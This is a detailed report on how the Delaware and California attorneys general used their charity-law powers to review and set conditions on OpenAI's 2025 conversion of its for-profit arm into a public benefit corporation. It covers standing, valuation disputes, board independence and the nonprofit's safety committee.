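# How the Delaware and California Attorneys General Coordinated on OpenAI's Restructuring

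## Why did both Delaware and California have power over OpenAI's restructuring?

In October 2025 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had spent more than a year looking into the change, and each agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made a series of commitments. Their authority came from their role overseeing charities, not from anything specific to AI. OpenAI is controlled by a charity, and both states had power over that charity because its founders incorporated it in Delaware and based it in California.

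### The charity and its company

The charity is OpenAI, Inc., now named the OpenAI Foundation. This report calls it "the nonprofit", and official documents call it the "NFP". Its founders created it in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Donations soon fell far short of the cost of computing power. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 did in 2018, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to Bonta.

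In 2019 the nonprofit's board set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The board kept control of the subsidiary and capped what investors could earn, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The first investors could make up to 100 times their stake. A coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations called that cap preposterous in its *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, which it sent to Bonta in April 2025.

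By 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares, and that December OpenAI published a plan to provide them. A new public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would own some of its stock and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. This would have made the nonprofit rich but ended its control of the business. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to both attorneys general from law professors, former OpenAI employees and advocacy groups, compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

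The recapitalization that closed in October 2025 leaves the nonprofit in control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit appoints every director of the PBC and can replace them at any time. It also owns 26% of the stock, worth about $130 billion at closing, which values the whole company at roughly $500 billion. Microsoft holds about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. Everyone's shares now rise in proportion to the company's value, with no cap. The nonprofit also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It receives them only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases the further the price is above that mark.

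People disagree about whether 26% was a fair stake for the nonprofit. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left it with over half the company, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported. In its reply, OpenAI relies on the warrant, but it describes the extra stake only as "significant" and doesn't give a number of shares, so outsiders can't value it from that description.

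### Who can sue for all of humanity

Shareholders who think a company's directors have cheated them can sue. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is meant to serve are often too scattered to hire a lawyer or even to know that they are its beneficiaries. OpenAI's nonprofit is an extreme case because its stated mission is to benefit all of humanity.

English common law gave the job to the Crown's senior lawyer, the attorney general, who acted for the king to protect subjects who couldn't defend themselves. The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute, traces the modern American role to that office. The legal scholar Evelyn Brody writes that basically every state attorney general has inherited the role, though the rules vary somewhat from state to state.

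Courts tend to leave enforcement against charities to the attorney general, who also decides when to leave a charity alone. If any member of the public could sue, a charity might constantly have to defend itself against people who could not show a personal stake in the case. In April 2025, Bonta's office refused to grant "relator status", the permission that a private person needs to sue in the attorney general's place, to Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was already suing the company. Musk's existing lawsuit continued, and OpenAI notified the federal judge in that case of the refusal in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). According to Tong's Reuters report, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the office thought that Musk had not shown a benefit to the public and that he seemed to want the charity's assets for private purposes.

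### Delaware's claim

OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, and under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal workings. Delaware law therefore determines what the nonprofit's directors owe to its mission. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Jennings said that the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity".

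Delaware Code's *State Department of Justice* chapter preserves whatever powers the attorney general had under common law before 1969. It also allows the office to investigate matters of "public peace, safety and justice" and to subpoena witnesses and evidence. That list of powers does not mention charities, so the basis for the office's authority over them has to be found in case law.

The clearest case on the attorney general's power over Delaware charities is the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979). Howard Hughes had founded a medical charity in Delaware with himself as its sole trustee, and died in 1976 without naming a successor. The attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate sued together over who should run it. The institute conceded that the attorney general had authority over a Delaware charity and asked the court to dismiss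 only the administrator. The court agreed, because the attorney general has "the exclusive power to bring actions to enforce charitable trusts". The attorney general's standing was therefore not in dispute, but the court's reasoning leaves little doubt about it.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) is closer to OpenAI's situation, since it also concerned a charity that exchanged one kind of stake for another in a deal with many conflicts of interest. The F.M. Kirby Foundation had most of its money in Alleghany, a company whose chairman was also president of the foundation's board. In 1985 the foundation traded about 1.1 million Alleghany shares for about 2.1 million American Express shares that Alleghany owned. All four of the foundation's directors held large blocks of Alleghany stock, and nobody hired a banker to confirm for the foundation that the price was fair. The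 attorney general joined a family lawsuit to challenge the swap on the public's behalf, but lost. The court found that the exchange was fundamentally fair and did not endanger the charity's purpose.

Under the ruling, Delaware's attorney general can challenge a charity's deal, including OpenAI's, and a court then decides whether the challenge has merit. The ruling also holds that those who control a charity have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Not for Private Gain quoted this passage to both attorneys general's offices.

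Delaware's attorney general also has a power that no other state shares. Under the Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that has abused its powers, though it seems unlikely that anyone would want that for OpenAI.

Delaware has no procedure for approving deals like this one. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in DELAWARE* lists no defined requirement that a charity notify the attorney general of an asset sale or submit it for review. The Delaware Code has special rules for nonprofit health-care providers that convert to for-profit ownership, but no similar rules cover an AI company. In those health-care conversions, the attorney general makes a first determination of how much of the value belongs to the public, and the Court of Chancery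 must approve it.

### California's claim

Bonta's authority is set out more clearly in statute. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which starts at section 12580 of the Government Code, makes the attorney general the main supervisor of charities. Section 12582.1 defines "charitable corporation" to include a "foreign" nonprofit, meaning one incorporated in another state or country, that is "doing business or holding property in this State" for charitable purposes. This covers OpenAI's nonprofit, which is incorporated in Delaware but has done business and held property in California since it began.

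Section 12588 allows the attorney general to investigate such a corporation's transactions to find out whether it is carrying out the purposes in its founding documents. The office can order people to testify under oath and hand over records. The coalition's petition also cites section 12591, which grants these powers in addition to the common-law ones, and a 1964 California case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, which recognizes the attorney general as the public's representative in overseeing charities. Bonta's office relied on sections 12580, 12582.1 and 12588 in its written agreement with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), "the California memorandum" from here on.

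California's interest centers on OpenAI's charitable assets. In December 2024, a deputy to Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked what they were worth and how the company planned to move them, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. The state had a precedent in Blue Cross of California, which moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and ended up giving more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

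### Where the two claims meet

Both attorneys general could demand documents from OpenAI and sue over a misuse of its charitable assets. Both would have judged the deal against the same purpose clause in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. It is less clear which state's law applies when the two conflict. The coalition behind the petition argued that Delaware law governed the nonprofit's internal business, such as bylaws and board meetings. It argued that California law governed the assets because the nonprofit had built them up there, giving California the "more significant relationship" to them.

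OpenAI might well have contested California's authority. A footnote to its May 2025 letter mentioned the scope of Bonta's authority and the choice between California and Delaware law, but OpenAI declined to argue either point while it was in "productive cooperation" with both offices. The parties therefore finished the deal without asking a court to settle these questions. The California memorandum recognizes both states' connections to the nonprofit, stating that its directors owe their duties "in accordance with Delaware law" and that it "operates and holds charitable assets in California".

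The states also have different rules on notice. The petitioners argued that California law required OpenAI to report the 2019 transfer of assets to the attorney general. OpenAI replied that it had reported the change, citing a registration filing from November 2020, about twenty months after it announced the new subsidiary. OpenAI notified Bonta's office of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October 2025, about two weeks before the signing.

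Two states have had an interest in the same charity before. Alfred I. DuPont's will provided for the medical care of children and the elderly, with priority for Delaware residents, through a trust and a foundation. Nonprofit Issues' *Delaware AG may protect Delaware residents in Florida trust case* recounts that Delaware's attorney general sued the trustees in the late 1970s, even though both were administered in Florida. Delaware's interest in that case came from the beneficiaries, whereas its interest in OpenAI came from OpenAI's Delaware charter and California's came from the assets there.

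### What "not objecting" means

The attorneys general of Delaware and California each had the power to sue over OpenAI's recapitalization, and each said they would not use it against this transaction. California's attorney general, Bonta, told Fortune that his office would "not be in court opposing OpenAI's recapitalization plan". His Delaware counterpart, Jennings, issued a document titled Statement of No Objection (here "the Delaware statement"). News reports often described the two states as "approving" the recapitalization, and *OpenAI says Musk seeks to usurp states’ authority over for-profit transition* (Swift, 2025) used that word. But neither state issued an approval in the ordinary sense of a licence without which the deal would be unlawful.

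In the California memorandum, Bonta promised that he "shall not object" provided that OpenAI has left out no material facts, nothing material about the business changes in a way that would require an update, and the nonprofit's board approves the deal. He also reserved all his rights and relied on OpenAI's representations, including that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, so a false statement by OpenAI would undercut the basis of his promise.

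Neither promise bound anyone else. The day after the deal closed, Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" and vowed to continue the legal fight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI answered in court filings that Musk was trying to "usurp" the two states' authority.

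### If only one state had objected

Neither attorney general sued to stop the deal, so what a split would have led to is a matter of inference.

If Jennings had objected and Bonta had not, she would presumably have asked the Court of Chancery to stop the transaction while the case ran. Bonta's promise would have been little use to OpenAI there, since the California memorandum applies only to the parties who signed it. Jennings would have had a strong argument against the first plan, namely that a charity whose purpose is to steer AGI cannot serve that purpose by giving up control. The revised plan kept the nonprofit in control, so more of the dispute would have been about price and the details of that control. *Oberly* suggests that a judge might have found the price fair.

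If Bonta had objected alone, he would probably have sued in a California court to protect the assets. OpenAI would then have had good reason to press the arguments it had kept in a footnote and say that the conduct of a Delaware board is a matter for Delaware. It could also have pointed out that the attorney general of Delaware, whose law governs those directors, had reviewed the same deal and allowed it. This makes Bonta's case seem the weaker of the two legally, but far from hopeless, because section 12582.1 plainly covers the nonprofit and a California judge's orders could have reached its headquarters and operations.

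Either attorney general might have gained leverage by suing, even without winning, because OpenAI was short of time. It had told Bonta that its recent investments depended on "near-term structure changes". The petitioners cited a *New York Times* report that investors in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 had given the company two years to convert before their money turned into debt. A lawsuit from either state could have taken up much of that time. Neither attorney general had a legal veto, but each could have had something close to one while a case lasted. OpenAI would have had to settle with whichever office wanted more, and a concession to one could have reopened terms that the other had already accepted.

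## How did the two offices work together up to October 2025?

The two offices ran separate investigations but worked together at a few points. They did so most clearly in September 2025, when Jennings and Bonta met OpenAI's lawyers in Wilmington, Delaware, and sent the company's board a joint letter. Jennings also credits both offices with getting OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control in May 2025. Otherwise, each office mostly acted on its own, opening its own review, taking its own position on Elon Musk's lawsuit and announcing its own terms.

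### Two investigations begin

Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024, in reaction to news of OpenAI's plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

The start of California's investigation is harder to date. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta described an investigation lasting "the last year and a half". A year and a half before 28 October 2025 was April 2024, about five months before Reuters reported the plan he was apparently investigating. He may have rounded up or included earlier work on complaints about OpenAI. The consumer group Public Citizen had sent him four letters between January and September 2024, arguing that OpenAI no longer operated like a nonprofit.

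According to CalMatters (2025), Bloomberg reported talks between OpenAI and Bonta's office in November 2024. On 6 December, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin sent OpenAI the letter about its charitable assets and gave it until 8 January to reply. California may therefore have started before Delaware, although Delaware's first firmly dated step came earlier.

Jennings was also much more open than Bonta about what she was doing. Bonta's office told CalMatters in January 2025 that it couldn't comment on "an ongoing investigation". By April it would not even confirm or deny that it was investigating, according to Value the Markets' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion*.

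Meta, an OpenAI competitor, also wrote to Bonta on 12 December 2024, urging him to stop the conversion. It warned that other startups might copy OpenAI by using nonprofit tax status until they began to make money.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk was suing OpenAI in federal court in California, partly to stop the conversion. He had named Bonta, California's attorney general, as a defendant, according to Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, chose to file an amicus brief, which is a way for someone outside a case to inform the judge. Business Standard dates the brief to 29 December 2024 and reports that Jennings told the court she was reviewing OpenAI's proposed changes.

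The timing mattered because the judge was about to rule on a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the conversion while the case continued. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, thought Delaware's monitoring should make a judge less willing to step in. Musk's side saw this risk and replied in January that the investigation was welcome but late, and that Delaware could not protect the plaintiffs' interests in any case, according to *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025).

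Bonta's office took its own position in April 2025, when it refused Musk permission to sue in the attorney general's place. Musk had led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI that February. Tong reported that Musk's lawyer replied the day after the refusal, saying that the office had misunderstood the bid and that Musk didn't want to buy OpenAI if it kept its existing nonprofit structure.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* states that both attorneys general filed court papers challenging the restructuring. That is probably an overstatement, since contemporary reports describe a Delaware brief about a pending review and California's refusal to help Musk. Neither office backed his attempt to stop the deal, and both kept their own decisions open. ArcaMax reported that a jury later rejected Musk's suit because he had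 waited too long to file it.

### The petitions of April 2025

Two groups asked the attorneys general to act in April. One, a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations, sent its 9 April petition to Bonta alone. According to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, the coalition accused the nonprofit of letting charitable assets be "diverted for private profit". It wanted Bonta to block the restructuring, value the assets properly and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI.

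Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, sent to both offices on 17 April by former employees, law professors and advocates, argued that the plan would weaken the attorneys general as well as the charity. An attorney general can hold the nonprofit's directors to its mission, and those directors controlled the business. If they gave up that control, neither state could use its power over the charity to influence decisions about AI. Fortune reported that the signatories urged the two offices to halt the restructuring, demand more information and make sure that the nonprofit stayed in charge.

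### OpenAI changes its plan

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Jennings later said the change followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. OpenAI gave the two offices less credit. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a 15 May letter to Bonta, its lawyers wrote that the board had decided after "serious deliberation", consultation with civic leaders and engagement with both offices.

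According to both accounts, the two states played a part in the decision, but neither account distinguishes Delaware's requests from California's. OpenAI also faced Musk's lawsuit and a lot of public criticism, but the attorneys general probably had the most influence. OpenAI could ignore a petition, but it had little hope of closing the deal on time if either state sued.

The letter of 15 May was a reply to the coalition's petition, which is presumably why it went to Bonta and not to Jennings. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the petition attacked a plan that no longer existed. Since the nonprofit would keep control, they said, there was no conversion to block and no reason to use Musk's bid for control to value the charity's assets. They also rejected the comparison with the health insurers that became for-profit companies in the 1990s, because those cases relied on statutes written for health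 care.

The lawyers also defended the 2019 transfer of assets. They said the nonprofit had received a stake in the new business equal to the fair market value of what it gave up, based on an independent valuation that its board had requested. The nonprofit still held that stake and its right to profits above the investors' caps, they said, and these were now its main charitable assets.

Some critics thought the new plan fixed only part of the problem. In a second letter to both offices that May, Not For Private Gain (2025) said it might be "a step in the right direction" but pointed out that control over who sits on the board is weaker than control over the business. If the nonprofit fired PBC directors for putting profit first, their replacements would still have to weigh profit against the mission and might make the same choice.

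The group asked both attorneys general to require a clause in the PBC's charter putting the mission above everything else. The final terms partly met this request by requiring PBC directors to consider only the mission when they decide matters of safety and security. On other matters, the usual balancing applies.

### The joint letter on ChatGPT and children

The death of Adam Raine led to the two offices' most visible cooperation. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. News reports had also linked a murder-suicide in Connecticut to a user's exchanges with a chatbot.

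Jennings and Bonta met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington in the first week of September and sent their letter to OpenAI's board on 5 September. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote (quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*). Their teams had asked OpenAI for information about its current safety precautions and governance, and they expected it to take immediate remedial action, according to The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. The published accounts mention no deadline and no list of required product changes.

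Jennings and Bonta based these demands on charity law. OpenAI's founding documents commit it to developing AI safely for everyone's benefit, and the attorneys general argued that a company has to avoid harming people before it can claim to benefit them. They said that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it. According to *Too Much Chatter?*, a law firm's summary of the letter (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025), they also reminded the board that the recapitalization was "subject to review" by both states.

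This was an unusually broad reading of a charity regulator's job. State officials normally deal with a dangerous product through consumer protection law, and 44 attorneys general had warned OpenAI and other AI companies about children and chatbots in August 2025. The theory that a harmful chatbot breaches a charity's mission would have been hard to prove in court, partly because the nonprofit's board doesn't design ChatGPT. But Jennings and Bonta did not have to prove it in September. OpenAI needed their agreement within weeks, so it had good reason to satisfy them on safety even if it doubted their legal argument.

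Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta, too, noted that OpenAI had an incentive beyond user safety to make changes. He was speaking after a separate meeting with Altman and other executives that month, and said he was encouraged by their response. OpenAI had by then announced parental controls and was working on software to estimate a user's age. Those steps also followed the Raine family's lawsuit, so they can't be attributed to the joint letter alone. The letter did have some influence on the California memorandum, in which OpenAI promised to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers.

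### Notices and announcements in October

OpenAI sent Bonta's office formal notices on 10 and 13 October, near the end of the negotiations. By then Delaware's review had been under way for a year, and the company had been dealing with both states for months.

Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed the California memorandum for Bonta's office on 27 October, and Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel, signed it for OpenAI. Both attorneys general announced their decisions the next day. Jennings described "a long and intensive negotiation" and thanked Bonta and his staff for their "critical partnership". Bonta said his office had won concessions on charitable assets and safety, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

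The two states plainly coordinated their timing but did not issue a joint agreement. California had a contract signed by OpenAI, while Delaware had a statement that Jennings issued after securing a list of commitments.

### Was the nonprofit paid enough?

The largest financial question was what the nonprofit should get for giving up its claim to profits above the investors' caps. Suppose an early investor put in $1 billion with a cap of 100 times that amount, and its holding grew to $300 billion. Under the old structure, the investor would have kept $100 billion and the nonprofit would have received the other $200 billion, but with ordinary shares the investor keeps all $300 billion.

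The nonprofit's old right was therefore worth little if OpenAI did moderately well, but a vast amount if AGI made the company as valuable as its founders thought possible. The nonprofit exchanged that right for 26% of the PBC's stock and a warrant for more. Whether the trade was fair depends heavily on the probability of such extreme outcomes, which nobody can observe.

On 11 September 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would receive a $100 billion stake. Public Citizen thought this was probably too low and wrote to both offices the next day. In the *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, its co-president Robert Weissman argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the difference between OpenAI's estimated value of $500 billion and what it would be worth if the caps stayed. He wrote that this difference "may very well be more than $100 billion".

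Weissman's method is sensible, but he had no figure for the value of OpenAI with the caps in place. The company's valuation had risen from $86 billion in less than two years, and he accepted that new technology and a growing market share explained some of the rise. OpenAI had also told Bonta that its unusual structure was driving investors away. If so, removing the caps made the whole company more valuable rather than only moving money from the charity to investors.

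He also wrote before the terms were final. At closing, the nonprofit's shares were worth about $130 billion. The two offices may have negotiated the increase from the September figure, or that figure may just have been a round number.

Weissman also objected to giving the shares to the nonprofit. He saw it as a "rubber stamp" for the business and thought that giving it more money would only create a corporate foundation that served the company's interests. He wanted the shares to go to independent charities, but the attorneys general did not require that.

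To help judge the price, Jennings's office hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as its financial adviser and lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman. They supported Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks with OpenAI. Jennings's spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer that state intervention of this kind is rare in Delaware and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals.

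Jennings named fair financial treatment of the nonprofit as one of her three main aims, so her decision not to object implies that she was satisfied on that point. However, her announcement does not include a valuation or Moelis's conclusions.

California Attorney General Bonta's office also had advisers, whom it mentions in the memorandum but does not name. The office did not state there that it had found the price fair, and it relied on OpenAI's own assurance, which is weaker than an independent finding.

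Neither the memorandum nor Jennings's announcement contains a figure to compare with Weissman's. Weissman did not show that the nonprofit was underpaid, but the attorneys general asked the public to take it largely on trust that the price was fair.

### Who did what

Jennings's announcement credits Bonta's office several times and says her office "coordinated" with it, but does not describe how they worked together. In a press release about the September letter, the California Department of Justice described Bonta's office as "working alongside" Jennings in the review. Neither says whether the offices exchanged OpenAI's documents, whether California saw Moelis's analysis, or whether one office led on particular subjects.

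The California memorandum and Delaware's announcement share some of the same wording. Both states secured a power for the nonprofit's safety committee to halt a model's release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", and both texts bar PBC directors from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" on safety matters. The two offices are unlikely to have arrived at these phrases independently. They may have shared a draft, or OpenAI's lawyers may have offered the same language to both.

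## How do the two sets of terms differ, and must OpenAI stay in California?

The two states obtained largely the same terms. Both secured the nonprofit's power over the PBC's board, a rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, and a safety committee that can halt a model's release. The clearest difference is that OpenAI promised California it would keep its headquarters in the state. It could still leave if its directors could justify the move under their legal duties and gave Bonta's office 21 days' notice.

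California published its signed memorandum in full. For Delaware, this comparison relies on two accounts of the state's statement, not the full text. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release lists eight commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) has footnotes that match Delaware's numbered paragraphs to California's. A term missing from the press release may still be in Delaware's statement.

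| Subject | California memorandum | Delaware statement |
|---|---|---|
| PBC directors | Nonprofit alone appoints them and can remove them | Same |
| Mission | PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit | Same |
| Safety decisions | PBC directors consider only the mission | Same |
| Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Belongs to the nonprofit and can halt releases | Same |
| Directors only on the nonprofit's board | SSC chair and one "current" director within a year | At least two, including the SSC chair, within a year |
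| PBC's technology and staff | Nonprofit gets reasonable access, free of charge | Nonprofit gets access; press release doesn't mention cost |
| Independent majority on PBC board, annual public reports, yearly training for directors on both boards | Yes | Yes, though not in the press release |
| Risks to teenagers | OpenAI will keep working to reduce them | Not in the press release; probably in the statement |
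| Headquarters | In California, with exceptions | Not in the press release; probably no equivalent promise |

### Who chooses the PBC's directors

The nonprofit controls the PBC through its Class N stock, a special class of PBC shares. While it holds that stock, it alone appoints the PBC's directors. It would keep this power even if it sold its 26% stake, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

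Both states' texts call the nonprofit's power to appoint directors "sole", but not its power to remove them. As Not For Private Gain explains, the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* both incorrectly described the removal power as the nonprofit's alone.

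The other shareholders would find it hard to remove a director against the nonprofit's wishes. If the nonprofit voted its 26% against the removal, the owners of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it, so Microsoft could block it by also voting its 27% against. Removing a director would become easier if the nonprofit sold shares or OpenAI diluted the nonprofit's stake by issuing more, so the 26% stake still helps protect the nonprofit's control.

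### What counts as a safety decision

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, so they could not count the billions a dangerous-looking model might earn as a reason to release it. They could still consider revenue when setting prices or deciding which laws to lobby for. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

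The SSC can also require changes to a model without halting its release. In the California memorandum, OpenAI promised a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety actions.

The boundaries of that right are unclear. The memorandum ties them to OpenAI's earlier practice and to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not made public when Not For Private Gain wrote in November 2025. The rule on safety decisions also covers everything SSC members do in that role, so the committee may have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as safety. Rob Wiblin, host of the November 2025 80,000 Hours podcast interview *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*, suggested that if the committee can define safety for itself, it could put almost any constraint on releases.

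Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the SSC when the deal closed. Under both states' terms, the chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's. The chair can attend every PBC board and committee meeting and receives the information PBC directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are given about safety. This should make it harder for the PBC to keep a safety problem from the SSC, at least once the PBC's board knows about it.

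The committee's resources were a weaker point. In November 2025 it had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote Not For Private Gain's statement, told 80,000 Hours that leaving the job to four volunteer directors would be "a big failure mode". The access terms could help, because California's version requires the PBC to give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs. If the two disagree over what that includes, the nonprofit's board has the final say.

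Both states also required the PBC to follow the OpenAI Charter, the company's published principles. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions" in a Financial Times interview quoted by Not For Private Gain. But the Charter is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and the group thinks it would have to be there to bind the PBC legally.

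### The problem of overlapping boards

When the deal closed, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the Not For Private Gain letters, told Obsolete that this overlap significantly undermines the nonprofit's power to hire and fire PBC directors. Three of the four SSC members served on both boards.

Todor Markov, another former employee, replied that the overlap matters less because the nonprofit's directors have a fiduciary duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. Directors who sit on both boards must still put the mission first when voting as nonprofit directors. Whitmer thought the overlap might also help, since shared directors could carry out the nonprofit's wishes at the PBC with less friction. He told 80,000 Hours that such overlaps are common within groups of related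 companies, but he would have preferred only about two people to serve on both boards.

The duty is hard to enforce. If SSC members let a risky model through, an attorney general would struggle to prove that they were thinking about the PBC's profits rather than making an honest mistake about the risk. Not For Private Gain therefore asked the attorneys general to require records, made at the time, showing that the SSC had considered only the mission. The yearly training on directors' duties may help directors who want to act properly but find it hard to keep their two roles apart, though it would do little about those who put the PBC first.

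Not For Private Gain argues that if most of the directors did that, the nonprofit's power over appointments would mainly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The group cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special powers for the nonprofit's board to fend off Musk's takeover bid.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. But he returned within days, which suggests that a board can have the legal power to make a decision and still be unable to enforce it.

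The nonprofit's finances create another conflict that separate boards wouldn't remove. Its warrant pays out only if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold, and Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed over caution. Since the nonprofit could spend the money on its mission, even a director who cared only about the mission might feel some pressure to favor speed.

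Both states asked for a modest change in the boards' membership within a year. Under California's text, the SSC chair and "at least one current NFP director" are to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, that could mean an existing director had to leave the PBC's board. In its press release, Delaware asked for two nonprofit-only directors, including the chair, but did not specify that the other be a "current" director.

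OpenAI met the target by adding Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. His appointment meant that two of the nonprofit's 11 directors did not sit on the PBC's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, accepts that this satisfied the California memorandum but calls it the bare minimum.

Whitmer had wondered whether the new director would be a real safety expert or a "shill". Christiano is clearly an expert, and he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He also joined the SSC, where one vote matters more than on the 11-person board. On the full board, he and Kolter would still need four of the other nine directors for a majority.

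Because of this overlap, the nonprofit is a weak everyday check on the PBC. Its powers would matter more in a serious dispute, when directors might fear a lawsuit from either state, but the terms depend heavily on a few people being willing to act against a company they also help run.

### Who decides whether a director is independent

Both states required a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. Under the memorandum, an independent director can't be an employee or manager, or have any "relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". This test is demanding, but the PBC's board decides whether each director meets it.

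Obsolete applied the test to the directors in office when the deal closed. Altman failed it because he was an employee. Two watchdog groups said three others, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to benefit from its growth. If those ties count, only four of the PBC's eight directors were independent, one short of a majority. OpenAI counted everyone except Altman as independent.

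Business ties do not prove that a director will do what the company wants. D'Angelo voted to remove Altman in 2023, even though his company was an OpenAI customer. People who understand the industry but have no financial connection to it would also be hard to find. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that the attorneys general probably expected directors to handle such conflicts in the usual way, by disclosing them and stepping aside from some decisions. He thought OpenAI was too unusual for that to be enough.

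In July 2026, OpenAI added the heads of two banks to its board, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Neither is an OpenAI employee, but the PBC's board still has to decide whether their other interests could affect their judgment.

### Terms missing from Delaware's press release

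Several terms that only California published are also in Delaware's statement. Not For Private Gain cites matching Delaware paragraphs for the independent majority, the annual public reports and the training. The public reports go beyond Delaware law, which does not require PBCs to tell the public how they are serving their stated purpose.

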